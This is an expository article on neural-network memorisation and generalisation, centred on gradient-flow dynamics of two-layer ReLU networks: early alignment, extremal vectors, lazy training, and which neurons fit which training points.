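# How individual neurons come to fit specific training points, and what this means for generalisation

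## The network, its training, and what memorising means

An artificial neural network is a function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets those weights so that the outputs match a collection of labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to match every training label exactly, including wrong ones. Matching them all is called interpolation. Surprisingly, a network that does this is often still useful on new examples. A network is built from small parts called neurons, each of which responds to some training examples but not others. Researchers who study this puzzle at the level of neurons ask which examples each neuron comes to fit, and whether it fits them through a pattern they share or one at a time.

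### The two-layer ReLU network

Most of the exact theory concerns the smallest network in which the question makes sense. A two-layer ReLU network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and computes

$$h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is one neuron. Neuron $j$ consists of its input weights $w_j$, another list of $d$ numbers, and a single output weight $a_j$. The dot product $w_j\cdot x$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many versions add a constant, called a bias, inside the maximum. Leaving out the bias loses little, because appending a fixed 1 to every input has the same effect.

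When $d=2$, we can draw a neuron's weight vector $w_j$ as an arrow from the origin. The line through the origin at right angles to the arrow divides the plane into two halves (half-spaces in higher dimensions). On the half that the arrow points into, $w_j\cdot x$ is positive and the neuron is *active*, with an output proportional to the distance from the line. On the other half, its output is zero. For example, if $w_j=(1,1)$, the neuron is active at $(-1,3)$, where $w_j\cdot x=2$, but not at $(-2,1)$, where $w_j\cdot x=-1$. Doubling the arrow's length, or norm, doubles the output at every active point without moving the line. Turning the arrow also turns the line, so some points change sides.

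Training needs a measure of misfit, the loss. For $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with numerical labels the usual choice is the squared loss, and for two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ it is the logistic loss:

$$L_{\text{sq}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{log}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i h(x_i)}\big).$$

The squared loss reaches zero when the network interpolates, and training then stops. The logistic loss is always positive, so training keeps enlarging the weights long after every $h(x_i)$ has the right sign.

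Gradient descent starts from random weights, whose typical size is the initialisation scale, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: $w_j \leftarrow w_j-\eta\,\partial L/\partial w_j$, with step size $\eta$. Theorists mostly work with gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, because the path of the weights then solves a differential equation. For the squared loss it reads

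$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=\frac{a_j}{n}\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0}\big(y_i-h(x_i)\big)\,x_i,\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0}\big(y_i-h(x_i)\big)\,w_j\cdot x_i.$$

For the logistic loss, $y_i/(1+e^{y_i h(x_i)})$ takes the place of the error $y_i-h(x_i)$.

Both sums include only the points on which neuron $j$ is active, so a training point on the other side of the line has no influence on the neuron at that moment, however badly the network fits it. Each active point moves $w_j$ towards or away from itself, in proportion to the remaining error at that point. Neurons affect one another only through $h(x_i)$. Once some neurons have fitted a point, its error is close to zero and it has almost no effect on the others.

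### Networks that fit random labels

A good fit to the training set is useful only if the classifier also does well on new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The training error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, the true risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Classical statistical learning theory bounds this gap by the capacity of the model class, roughly the flexibility of the family of functions that the network could compute. If that family can fit any training set perfectly, the bound becomes vacuous.

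Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can fit random labels. They trained each network once on real data and once on a copy with random labels, which the images could not predict, without retuning the training settings. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons, ten outputs (one per class) and 1,209,866 weights fitted all the training images with their true labels and classified 50.51% of the test images correctly. With random labels, it fitted 99.34% of the training images and scored 10.61% on the test, about the same as guessing. A small convolutional network, a type that scans an image with repeated local filters, fitted all the training images both times, with test accuracies of 85.75% on true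 labels and 9.78% on random ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger convolutional network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor.

The two runs share the architecture, the number of weights and the algorithm. Any guarantee of generalisation that depends only on these must hold for both runs, so it can't guarantee better than the chance accuracy of the random-label run. The classical account can't explain the result by penalties on large weights and similar aids either, since the networks still generalised without them. The two-layer network's success is modest, since it gets half of the test images wrong, but it is odd that it still does five times better than chance after fitting its training data perfectly.

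Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised, reaching 90% only when all the labels were random. When only some were random, the same set of weights held both a usable pattern and a fit to labels that contradicted it.

A popular explanation is that gradient descent prefers "simple" solutions, such as those with small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theory had a theorem connecting simple model classes to a small gap, but no such theorem connects the simplicity of an individual network to good predictions. One result from the 2016 experiments also fits the explanation poorly. Zhang and colleagues used a linear method that picks the smallest-norm interpolating solution, and found that preprocessing the images halved the test error on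 handwritten digits but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether a network fitted to random labels acts like a lookup table with one entry per image. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels, starting each from different random weights. The networks' predictions came to agree on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident while disagreeing more and more. Networks trained on true labels agreed on both. The number of passes over the data needed for 95% training accuracy also fell as the dataset grew, following a curve $a+b/n$ with $a\approx 35$ for random labels and $a\approx 10$ for true ones. In a table with independent entries, extra images shouldn't make any one image quicker to store. The fall may be less strange than it looks, because multiplying the curve by $n$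 gives a fixed number of image presentations, roughly 75,000, plus a constant number per image. But the fall for random labels also appeared when Attri and Guth kept the number of updates per pass about constant, and they leave the mechanism open.

### Three meanings of memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" in at least three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The random-label experiments use the plainest sense of memorising, which is fitting labels that carry no pattern. If a coin toss produced a label, the network could only have learned it from that example. This definition can be applied only when the experimenter knows which labels are noise.

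Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that applies to any example. For a training algorithm $A$ and a dataset $S$, the memorisation of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example, $h$ here stands for the trained classifier, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 95% of networks get a photograph right after training on it, and 15% do when it was left out, the score is 0.8. Without example $i$ in the training set, $x_i$ is just another test point, so the average score over examples and datasets equals the expected generalisation gap. By that identity the two-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 100% training and about 50% test accuracy, has an average score of around 0.5 on correctly labelled photographs.

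In the third sense, an example is memorised if it can be recovered from the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) discusses a widely used definition for language models, under which a training example is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. A match alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the prompt may already contain the text, or the text may be easy to predict, like the numbers from 1 to 100. If the same procedure also produces comparable texts that were never in the training data, then producing a training text is no evidence of memorisation. For image classifiers, the counterpart of extraction is reconstructing training images from the weights.

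In practice, these senses of memorising don't always apply to the same images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated leave-one-out scores on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images included mislabelled pictures and outliers, but also correctly labelled pictures that were atypical of their class. The labels on these atypical pictures aren't noise, and fitting them may even help with similar pictures in the test set. The pictures still count as memorised because the networks couldn't predict their labels from the other images.

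A passage repeated in the training data can be easy to extract and still have a leave-one-out score near zero. Repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a text, but it also means that near-copies remain when one copy is left out. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million news documents, and compared how well the models predicted each document with and without having trained on it. An article generated from a stock-options template, which had many near-copies, scored 0.036. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39).

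Fitting random labels doesn't imply that the inputs can be recovered from the network. The 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10 amount to about 21 kilobytes of information, and the images to about 150 megabytes. A network could in principle fit all the labels while storing very little information about the images, although Feldman notes that real networks are known to memorise much more than labels.

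### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by how much harm fitting wrong labels does as the training set grows without limit. Let $R_n$ be the expected test error after training on $n$ noisy examples, and $R^*$ the lowest error that any method could reach. Overfitting is benign if $R_n$ tends to $R^*$. It is catastrophic if the predictions end up no better than random guessing or, when the labels are numbers, if the error grows without bound. It is tempered if $R_n$ settles at a value between these two extremes.

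The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is an example of the tempered kind. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10% of the training labels are wrong. With enough data, the closest point almost always belongs to the right class, but its label is still wrong 10% of the time, however much data is added. Fitting a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point is catastrophic, because the curve swings wildly between the points. A benign method limits the effect of each wrong label to a region so small that new points almost never fall in it.

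Mallinar and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network to separate animals from vehicles, with some of the labels flipped. Interpolation was tempered, meaning that the extra error persisted as the training set grew. When they stopped training before interpolation, the result was benign. Many proofs of benign overfitting, including one for two-layer networks, assume that inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are training points. The experiments don't contradict these proofs, because Mallinar and colleagues hold the dimension fixed as the data grow, which they consider more realistic.

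### How many neurons it takes to fit n points

A network with $n$ neurons can fit any labels on $n$ examples, even if all but one of its neurons are active on several examples. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple way to build such a network. They project the inputs onto a line so that the points fall in order, and use biases to place the threshold of neuron $j$ just below the $j$-th point. The first neuron is then active on every point, the second on all but the first, and the last on only one. They choose the output weights in turn, so that $a_1$ fits the first point, $a_2$ corrects whatever error is left at the second, and so on.

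Far fewer neurons can be enough. Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) proves that $\lceil n/d\rceil$ threshold neurons ($n/d$ rounded up) can produce any two-class labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and that some labellings need that many. A threshold neuron outputs 1 when $w\cdot x$ exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. The points must be in general position, meaning that no hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space) contains more than $d$ of them.

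Any $d$ points from the smaller class lie on a hyperplane. Two parallel threshold neurons with opposite output weights, one switching on just before the hyperplane and the other just after it, add up to 1 inside a thin slab around it and 0 everywhere else. The slab contains those $d$ points and no others. The smaller class has at most $n/2$ points, so about $n/(2d)$ slabs, or $n/d$ neurons, are enough to cover it.

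Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, extended this to ReLU neurons and arbitrary numerical labels. They used pairs of ReLU neurons with almost equal input weights, $u+\delta v$ and $u$, and output weights $1/\delta$ and $-1/\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the pair's outputs sum to zero at the training points on one side of a hyperplane and to $v\cdot x$ at those on the other. Subtracting a second pair with a slightly shifted threshold leaves $v\cdot x$ inside a thin slab and zero outside it. The slab holds $d$ points and $v$ has $d$ free entries, so $v$ can be chosen to make $v\cdot x_i=y_i$ at every point in the slab. Repeating this for each group of $d$ points takes $4\lceil n/d\rceil$ neurons. The CIFAR-10 images in the 2016 experiments had 2,352 numbers each after cropping. If they were in general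 position, 88 neurons could fit any labelling of all 50,000 images, with the class written as a single number.

General position matters a good deal, because some sets of $n$ points need at least $n-2$ ReLU neurons in a two-layer network, as Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*. One example is a set of points along a straight line whose labels alternate between high and low. The output has to bend at every point except the two ends, and each neuron adds at most one bend. The slabs also need very large weights. Bubeck and colleagues measure the total weight as the sum over neurons of $|a_j|$ times the norm of the input weights, with the bias included. For random data, this total is at least of order $n^2/\sqrt{d}$ in the slab network, while another of their constructions fits the labels approximately with a total of order $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic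 factors.

Very different arrangements of neurons can fit the same labels. In the ordered construction, the neurons' active sets are nested. In the slab construction, a single neuron may be active on a large part of the data, and groups of four neurons cancel out everywhere except at $d$ chosen points. Counting neurons gives no reason to expect either arrangement in a trained network. Gradient descent instead starts from random directions and moves each neuron according to the errors at the points where that neuron is active. These updates determine which neurons end up fitting which points.

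## How one neuron's direction and norm change during training

The two gradient-flow equations for neuron $j$ contain the same sum over its active points. Written as a vector of its own, that sum is

$$D_j=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0}\big(y_i-h(x_i)\big)\,x_i .$$

$D_j$ is an average of the training points in which each active point has its current error as its weight and the inactive points count as zeros. For the squared loss, the equations shrink to

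$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j D_j,\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}=w_j\cdot D_j .$$

Two neurons that are active on the same points have the same $D_j$, however different their weights.

For example, suppose the training set has two points, $x_1=(1,0)$ with label 1 and $x_2=(0,1)$ with label 2. Suppose also that the weights start so small that the network's output is close to zero, so we can treat the errors as equal to the labels. A neuron whose two input weights are both positive is active on both points, so its $D_j$ is $\frac12\big[1\cdot(1,0)+2\cdot(0,1)\big]=(0.5,1)$, with length 1.118. If only the first input weight is positive, the neuron is active on $x_1$ alone and $D_j=(0.5,0)$, with length 0.5. If only the second is positive, the neuron is active on $x_2$ alone and $D_j=(0,1)$, with length 1. A neuron with two negative input weights is active on neither point, so its $D_j$ is zero and its weights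 never change.

### A quantity that training conserves

The input and output weights of a neuron can't grow independently of each other. Differentiating the difference of their squares gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2\big)=2a_j\,(w_j\cdot D_j)-2\,w_j\cdot(a_jD_j)=0 ,$$

so $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. This holds for any data and any number of neurons. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of a finite size $\eta$ and changes the difference slightly, by an amount of order $\eta^2$ per step.

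Conservation often fixes the sign of the output weight. If $|a_j|$ starts out larger than $\|w_j\|$, then $a_j^2$ can never fall below the initial value of $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$, which is positive, so $a_j$ can't pass through zero. A *balanced* neuron starts with $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$ and stays balanced. Its output weight could reach zero only if all its input weights did too, and they can't do so in finite time because they shrink at most exponentially. In both cases, a neuron that raises the network's output at the start can never lower it later, so if the output is too high somewhere, other neurons have to bring it down. Only a neuron that starts with $\|w_j\|>|a_j|$ can change the sign of its output weight.

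Most of the theory assumes balanced neurons. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose random starting weights, is approximately balanced.

### Turning and growing

For a balanced neuron, the motion of $w_j$ splits neatly into a change of direction and a change of norm. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, derived the split by writing $w_j=r_ju_j$, where $r_j$ is the norm and $u_j$ the direction, a vector of length 1. Let $s_j$ be the sign of $a_j$, so that $a_j=s_jr_j$. A vector of fixed length can only move at right angles to itself, so the part of $a_jD_j$ that lies along $u_j$ changes the norm and the remainder changes the direction:

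$$\frac{1}{r_j}\frac{dr_j}{dt}=s_j\,u_j\cdot D_j,\qquad \frac{du_j}{dt}=s_j\big(D_j-(u_j\cdot D_j)\,u_j\big).$$

If $\varphi_j$ is the angle between $u_j$ and $s_jD_j$, the norm grows at the relative rate $\|D_j\|\cos\varphi_j$ and the direction turns at the speed $\|D_j\|\sin\varphi_j$. The neuron turns towards $D_j$ if its output weight is positive and away from $D_j$ if it is negative. It mostly turns when it is far from its target direction, that of $s_jD_j$, and mostly grows when it is close. When $\varphi_j$ is larger than a right angle, the cosine is negative, so the neuron shrinks while it turns.

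The norm $r_j$ doesn't appear in the turning equation. The input weights of a tiny neuron change slowly, because $a_j$ multiplies $D_j$ and is tiny too, but a short vector needs only a small change to point in a new direction. The two effects cancel exactly, so small neurons turn as fast as large ones. The norm, however, grows in proportion to its current size, so a neuron that starts at one millionth of its final size has to double about twenty times before it matters to the output.

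As long as $D_j$ stays constant, there is an exact solution. Every update to $w_j$ points along $D_j$, so the part of $w_j$ at right angles to $D_j$ never changes, and the neuron turns only because the part along $D_j$ grows. Starting from the angle $\varphi_0$, the norm after time $t$ is

$$r_j(t)=r_j(0)\big[\cosh(\|D_j\|t)+\cos\varphi_0\,\sinh(\|D_j\|t)\big],$$

which soon becomes almost equal to $\tfrac12(1+\cos\varphi_0)\,r_j(0)\,e^{\|D_j\|t}$.

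Suppose a neuron in the two-point example is active on both points, has a positive output weight, and starts 60° away from $(0.5,1)$. It comes within 5° of that direction after 2.3 units of time, and its norm grows tenfold in that time. These figures are the same for every starting norm small enough that the neuron barely affects the errors. The time it takes to reach a norm of 0.1 does depend on the starting norm. It takes 4.4 units from 0.001 and 10.6 units from 0.000001. In general, growing from a small size $\alpha$ to a size of about 1 takes roughly $\log(1/\alpha)/\|D_j\|$, while the time spent turning doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Town and colleagues therefore measure time in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$. As $\alpha$ tends to zero, the turning time in these units tends to zero, and the time needed to grow to a size of about 1 tends to $1/\|D_j\|$.

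### Early alignment and extremal vectors

Training from small weights therefore opens with a phase in which the neurons turn a long way while the network's output, and with it the loss, hardly changes. This phase is *early alignment*. While it lasts, $h(x_i)\approx 0$, so a neuron's $D_j$ depends only on which points it is active on. For the squared loss, its value for a neuron with input weights $w$ is

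$$D(w,0)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0}y_i\,x_i ,$$

where the 0 indicates that the network's output is zero. The logistic loss gives half of this.

Maennel and colleagues found that a single function on the sphere of directions governs the turning:

$$G(w)=w\cdot D(w,0)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\max(0,\,w\cdot x_i),\qquad \|w\|=1 .$$

$G$ measures how well the output of a neuron pointing in the direction $w$ matches the labels. While the same points stay active, moving $w$ changes $G$ at a rate set by $D(w,0)$, so the turning equation is steepest ascent on $G$ for neurons with positive output weights and steepest descent for the others. $G$ doesn't jump when $w$ crosses a boundary where a point switches on or off, because that point contributes zero at the boundary.

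Maennel and colleagues define an *extremal vector* as a direction at which $G$ has a strict local maximum or minimum. At such a direction, $w$ and $D(w,0)$ lie on the same line, so the neuron points either along the label-weighted average of the points on which it is active or directly away from it. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) uses a slightly wider definition that includes every direction where the neuron can stop turning while $D(w,0)$ is not zero.

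In the two-point example, a direction at an angle $\theta$ above the horizontal axis has $G=0.5\cos\theta+\sin\theta$ if it lies between the two inputs. $G$ is largest at 63.4°, the direction of $(0.5,1)$. Neurons with positive output weights that start between the inputs all turn towards this direction. Those with negative output weights shrink and turn away from it, and almost all of them end up active on neither point.

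A positive-output neuron active only on $x_1$ instead turns towards $(1,0)$ from below and never becomes active on $x_2$, although $G$ would rise further on the other side of $(1,0)$. This happens because the two inputs are at right angles, so adding multiples of $x_1$ to $w$ leaves $w\cdot x_2$ unchanged. If the inputs overlapped slightly ($x_1\cdot x_2>0$), the neuron would eventually cross over, become active on both points and turn towards the shared direction. If $x_1\cdot x_2$ were slightly negative, the direction of $x_1$ would itself be a local maximum of $G$. Whether a neuron settles on a single point or on a combination therefore depends on both the angles between the inputs and where the neuron starts.

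Each set of active points that a neuron can have gives at most one extremal vector, and the number of such sets grows no faster than about $n^d$. Nobody has a general count of extremal vectors, but in practice there are far fewer than this bound allows. Boursier and Flammarion report that earlier full analyses of particular kinds of data found one or two, except for one analysis that found four.

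Maennel and colleagues argued that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, a network of any width ends up computing one of finitely many functions determined by the training data. They illustrated this with a network of 200 neurons and five one-dimensional inputs labelled 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. When the starting weights were small, the inputs at which the neurons switch on gathered at a few places early in training, while the loss stayed almost flat. The network then learned the zigzag that joins the data points with straight lines. When the starting weights were larger, the same network fitted the points with a much more irregular curve.

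In the zigzag experiment, the neurons gathered at the training points. But when Maennel and colleagues drew the training points from a W-shaped function made of straight pieces, the neurons gathered at the corners of the W, so the complexity of the trained network depended on the function and not on the number of examples. The same turning process can therefore tie neurons to individual examples or to a pattern that many examples share.

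Their proof was partly informal and dealt with infinitely small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion gave a rigorous version for starting weights of finite size. They draw each neuron's weights at a scale of $\lambda/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, and require $\lambda$ to be below a threshold. At a time proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$, all the neurons are still small, and nearly every one either points along an extremal vector or is inactive on all the data and never moves again. The exceptions start almost directly opposite their target direction, where turning is arbitrarily slow. The theorem also assumes that the inputs and labels come from a continuous distribution, which excludes coincidences such as exact right angles, and that $G$ has no saddle points. A variant with stricter conditions allows saddle points.

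The threshold for $\lambda$ depends on the data but not on the width, so adding neurons doesn't weaken the alignment. How the threshold changes with the number of examples or the dimension is unclear in general. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) gives an explicit duration for the phase when there are several output classes, under a strong assumption about how the classes are separated. For $m$ neurons of initial size $\epsilon$, the duration is proportional to $\log\big(1/(\sqrt m\,\epsilon)\big)$. This is the same $\log(1/\lambda)$ dependence, since $\sqrt m\,\epsilon$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

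These results are about gradient flow, but early alignment also happens with finite steps. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) proves that when two neurons learn a linear function by ordinary gradient descent, both come within a fixed angle of the right directions after a number of steps that doesn't depend on how small the initial weights are. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to networks of any width and to stochastic gradient descent with one randomly chosen example per step. In one run with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, every neuron stayed within about 3° of the target line from step 4,340 onwards, while the error on new data fell below one millionth only at step 6,440.

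Pointing all the neurons in a few directions also has a cost, because those directions may be too few to fit every label.

### Small differences in growth rate become large differences in size

Once neurons have aligned, each neuron's norm grows exponentially at rate $\|D_j\|$, so moderate differences in this rate become large differences in norm. In the two-point example, the neuron active on both points grows at rate 1.118 and the neuron active only on $x_1$ at rate 0.5. If both start aligned with the same norm and the errors haven't yet changed, their norms differ by a factor of $e^{5\times 0.618}\approx 22$ after 5 units of time. From a norm of 0.001, the first reaches 0.27 and the second 0.012. Since a neuron's contribution to the output is the product of its input and output weights, the contributions differ by a factor of several hundred.

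The errors eventually fall, which makes the gap permanent. If these are the only two neurons, the faster one grows until $a_jw_j$ is almost exactly $(1,2)$, which fits both labels. The error at $x_1$ is then close to zero, so the slower neuron stops growing at a norm of about 0.026. It contributes less than a thousandth of the output at $x_1$, although it could have fitted that point alone. If both neurons had started at 0.000001, the slower one would have stopped at about 0.0006. Smaller starting weights give the faster neuron more time to outgrow the slower one before the errors fall.

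*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) uses this effect to explain why researchers can delete many small weights from a trained network without much harm. The "lottery" is the hypothesis that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone because of its lucky initial weights. Pinson argues that the lucky neurons are those that start close to their target direction. They grow early and fit the examples on which they are active, which reduces the errors on those examples and so slows the growth of every other neuron active on them.

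Pinson trained a network of 250 hidden neurons to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with airplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. She trained it in three ways: on 200 images starting from very small weights, on 200 images starting from weights of a conventional size (a standard deviation of 0.01), and on 2,000 images starting from weights of that same conventional size.

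When training started from very small weights, the loss stayed flat for a long time before it fell. A neuron's angle to its target direction before training largely predicted its final size, and its angle after 500 steps, before the loss dropped, predicted it very well. After training, Pinson could merge neurons that pointed in almost the same direction, which left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. When training started from weights of the conventional size, the flat stretch disappeared and the neurons aligned less. Merging them affected the loss, but the early angle still correlated with the final size. With 2,000 images, alignment was somewhat stronger than with 200 images at the same initial scale, but merging still affected the loss. The angle was less closely related to growth, though the early angle remained predictive. Pinson describes this network as underparameterised,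 but it has about 257,000 parameters for 2,000 images.

The experiment supports the claim that a neuron's starting direction affects its final size. It gives less support to the idea that neurons share a few directions, since 150 distinct neurons is a large number for 200 images, even in the most favourable setting. Pinson also didn't measure which images each neuron fitted, so the results don't show whether the largest neurons had learned features common to a class or quirks of particular photographs.

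Pinson also gives two reasons why early angles can't fully predict the outcome. First, groups of neurons with a shorter $D_j$ grow later, so a neuron that is small at step 500 may belong to a slow group and still become important. Second, once the loss starts to fall, the errors inside $D_j$ and the active sets change. This moves the target directions, so a neuron that was badly placed at first may later be well placed to fit the remaining error.

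Pinson's formula overstates how far apart the norms of two neurons with the same $D_j$ can grow. In the formula, the product of a neuron's input and output norms grows like $e^{c\,t\cos\varphi}$, where $c$ is proportional to $\|D_j\|$ and the angle $\varphi$ stays constant, so neurons with different angles would drift apart exponentially. In fact, the less aligned neuron turns towards $D_j$, and its growth rate soon catches up. By the exact solution above, if two balanced neurons start at the same size with angles $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ to the same constant $D_j$, the ratio of their norms settles at $(1+\cos\varphi_1)/(1+\cos\varphi_2)$. A neuron that starts fully aligned therefore ends up only twice as large as one that starts at a right angle. A gap that keeps widening, like the one in the two-point example, requires neurons with different $D_j$, which during early alignment means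 neurons that are active on different points.

Tsikouras and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind with Gaussian inputs and a linear target, so the pull on a neuron has the same strength whatever its direction. They prove that each neuron's final share of the function, among neurons with the same output sign, is proportional to the square of the initial value of $|a_j|+s_j\,\theta\cdot w_j$, where $\theta$ is the target direction. For balanced neurons of equal size, this is the square of $1+\cos\varphi_0$. In 60 runs with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948 at every width. The agreement is close, but a noiseless linear function is about the easiest target to learn, and the runs included no individual examples for a neuron to memorise.

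Tsikouras and colleagues show that a network can fit the same target well without its neurons aligning. Two neurons that point in opposite directions $u$ and $-u$, with opposite output weights, add up to a linear function along $u$, and several such pairs can add up to the target. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many such arrangements, all with zero loss, and gradient descent would stay at any of them if it started there. Neurons align because training starts from small weights, since the loss can be just as low without alignment.

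What individual neurons are doing is also hard to infer from the loss curve. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) describes a two-layer network using a simplified model that has no distinct neurons. For simple targets, the model predicted the steps in the real network's loss curve well, even where the network's neurons had clearly specialised.

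### When the starting weights are large

If the initial weights are large, a network can fit its training data while the neurons barely turn. To estimate roughly how much they turn, let $m$ neurons have weights of size $\alpha$, and let the inputs have length about 1. Changing a neuron's input weights by a small amount $\delta$ changes its output by about $\alpha\delta$, so if the changes from all $m$ neurons add up, the network's output changes by about $m\alpha\delta$. To move the output by 1, each neuron has to change by $\delta\approx 1/(m\alpha)$, which is a fraction $1/(m\alpha^2)$ of its own size. With 1,000 neurons and $\alpha=1$, each neuron changes by 0.1% of its size and turns by at most 0.06°. With $\alpha=0.001$, the fraction is 1,000, so small adjustments can't fit the data and the neurons have to grow. In this case, called the feature-learning regime, they also turn substantially.

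Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the other extreme *lazy training*. In this regime, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Chizat and colleagues prove that almost any smooth model, not just a neural network or a model with many parameters, can train this way if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor. The distance the weights travel shrinks in inverse proportion to the factor, while the predictions still change as much as is needed to fit the data.

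For a two-layer ReLU network, laziness means that the active sets stay essentially as they were at the start. The total change in a neuron's input weights is then approximately

$$\Delta w_j\approx \frac{a_j(0)}{n}\sum_{i:\,w_j(0)\cdot x_i>0}c_i\,x_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the error at $x_i$ added up over the whole of training. The coefficient $c_i$ is the same for every neuron. A random direction is active on any given point with probability one half, so each training example leaves a faint, scaled copy of itself in about half of the neurons. No neuron specialises in the example, and none of them contributes much to fitting it. In the lazy regime, then, it makes little sense to look for the neurons that fit a particular example, even if the network has fitted random labels perfectly.

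Chizat and colleagues compared the two regimes on data generated by a network with three neurons. When training started from small weights, the neurons turned to the directions of the original three. They hardly moved when the initial weights were large, yet the training loss still came close to zero. With 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data grew with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. The researchers also forced convolutional networks like those used in practice into the lazy regime, where they did worse on images and scored no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues conclude that laziness is unlikely to explain why deep networks succeed.

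Ordinary training probably lies between the extremes of very small and large starting weights. Pinson's networks with conventional starting weights showed only some of the behaviour that the small-weight theory predicts. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may work best in practice, since very small weights can stop the network from fitting its data and large ones can harm its predictions. Intermediate scales are also the hardest to analyse, because neurons turn and grow at the same time and the errors shift before alignment is complete. The evidence for deeper networks is mostly experimental. Boursier and Flammarion cite several studies that observed early alignment in more complex architectures and on real data.

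## Which training points each neuron fits when the inputs are unrelated

In the two-point example above, the inputs were at right angles, and a neuron that was active only on $x_1$ never became active on $x_2$. If every pair of training inputs is at right angles, a neuron that is inactive on a training point never becomes active on it. We can then work out which points each neuron will fit from the labels and the random initial weights, without training the network.

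Inputs are *orthonormal* if each has length 1 and the dot product of any two of them is zero. A $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ such inputs, so the theory covers only training sets with no more points than input dimensions. Independent random inputs are close to orthonormal when $d$ is large, which makes the assumption less artificial. In 10,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.01.

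### Each point acts on a neuron separately

Taking the dot product of the gradient-flow equation for $w_j$ with one training input $x_i$ removes every term of the sum except the one for point $i$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w_j\cdot x_i)=\frac{a_j}{n}\big(y_i-h(x_i)\big)\quad\text{if } w_j\cdot x_i>0,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The number $w_j\cdot x_i$ is the component of the neuron's weights along $x_i$. Only the error at $x_i$ changes it. If it starts negative, it never changes, so a neuron can lose training points but never gain them.

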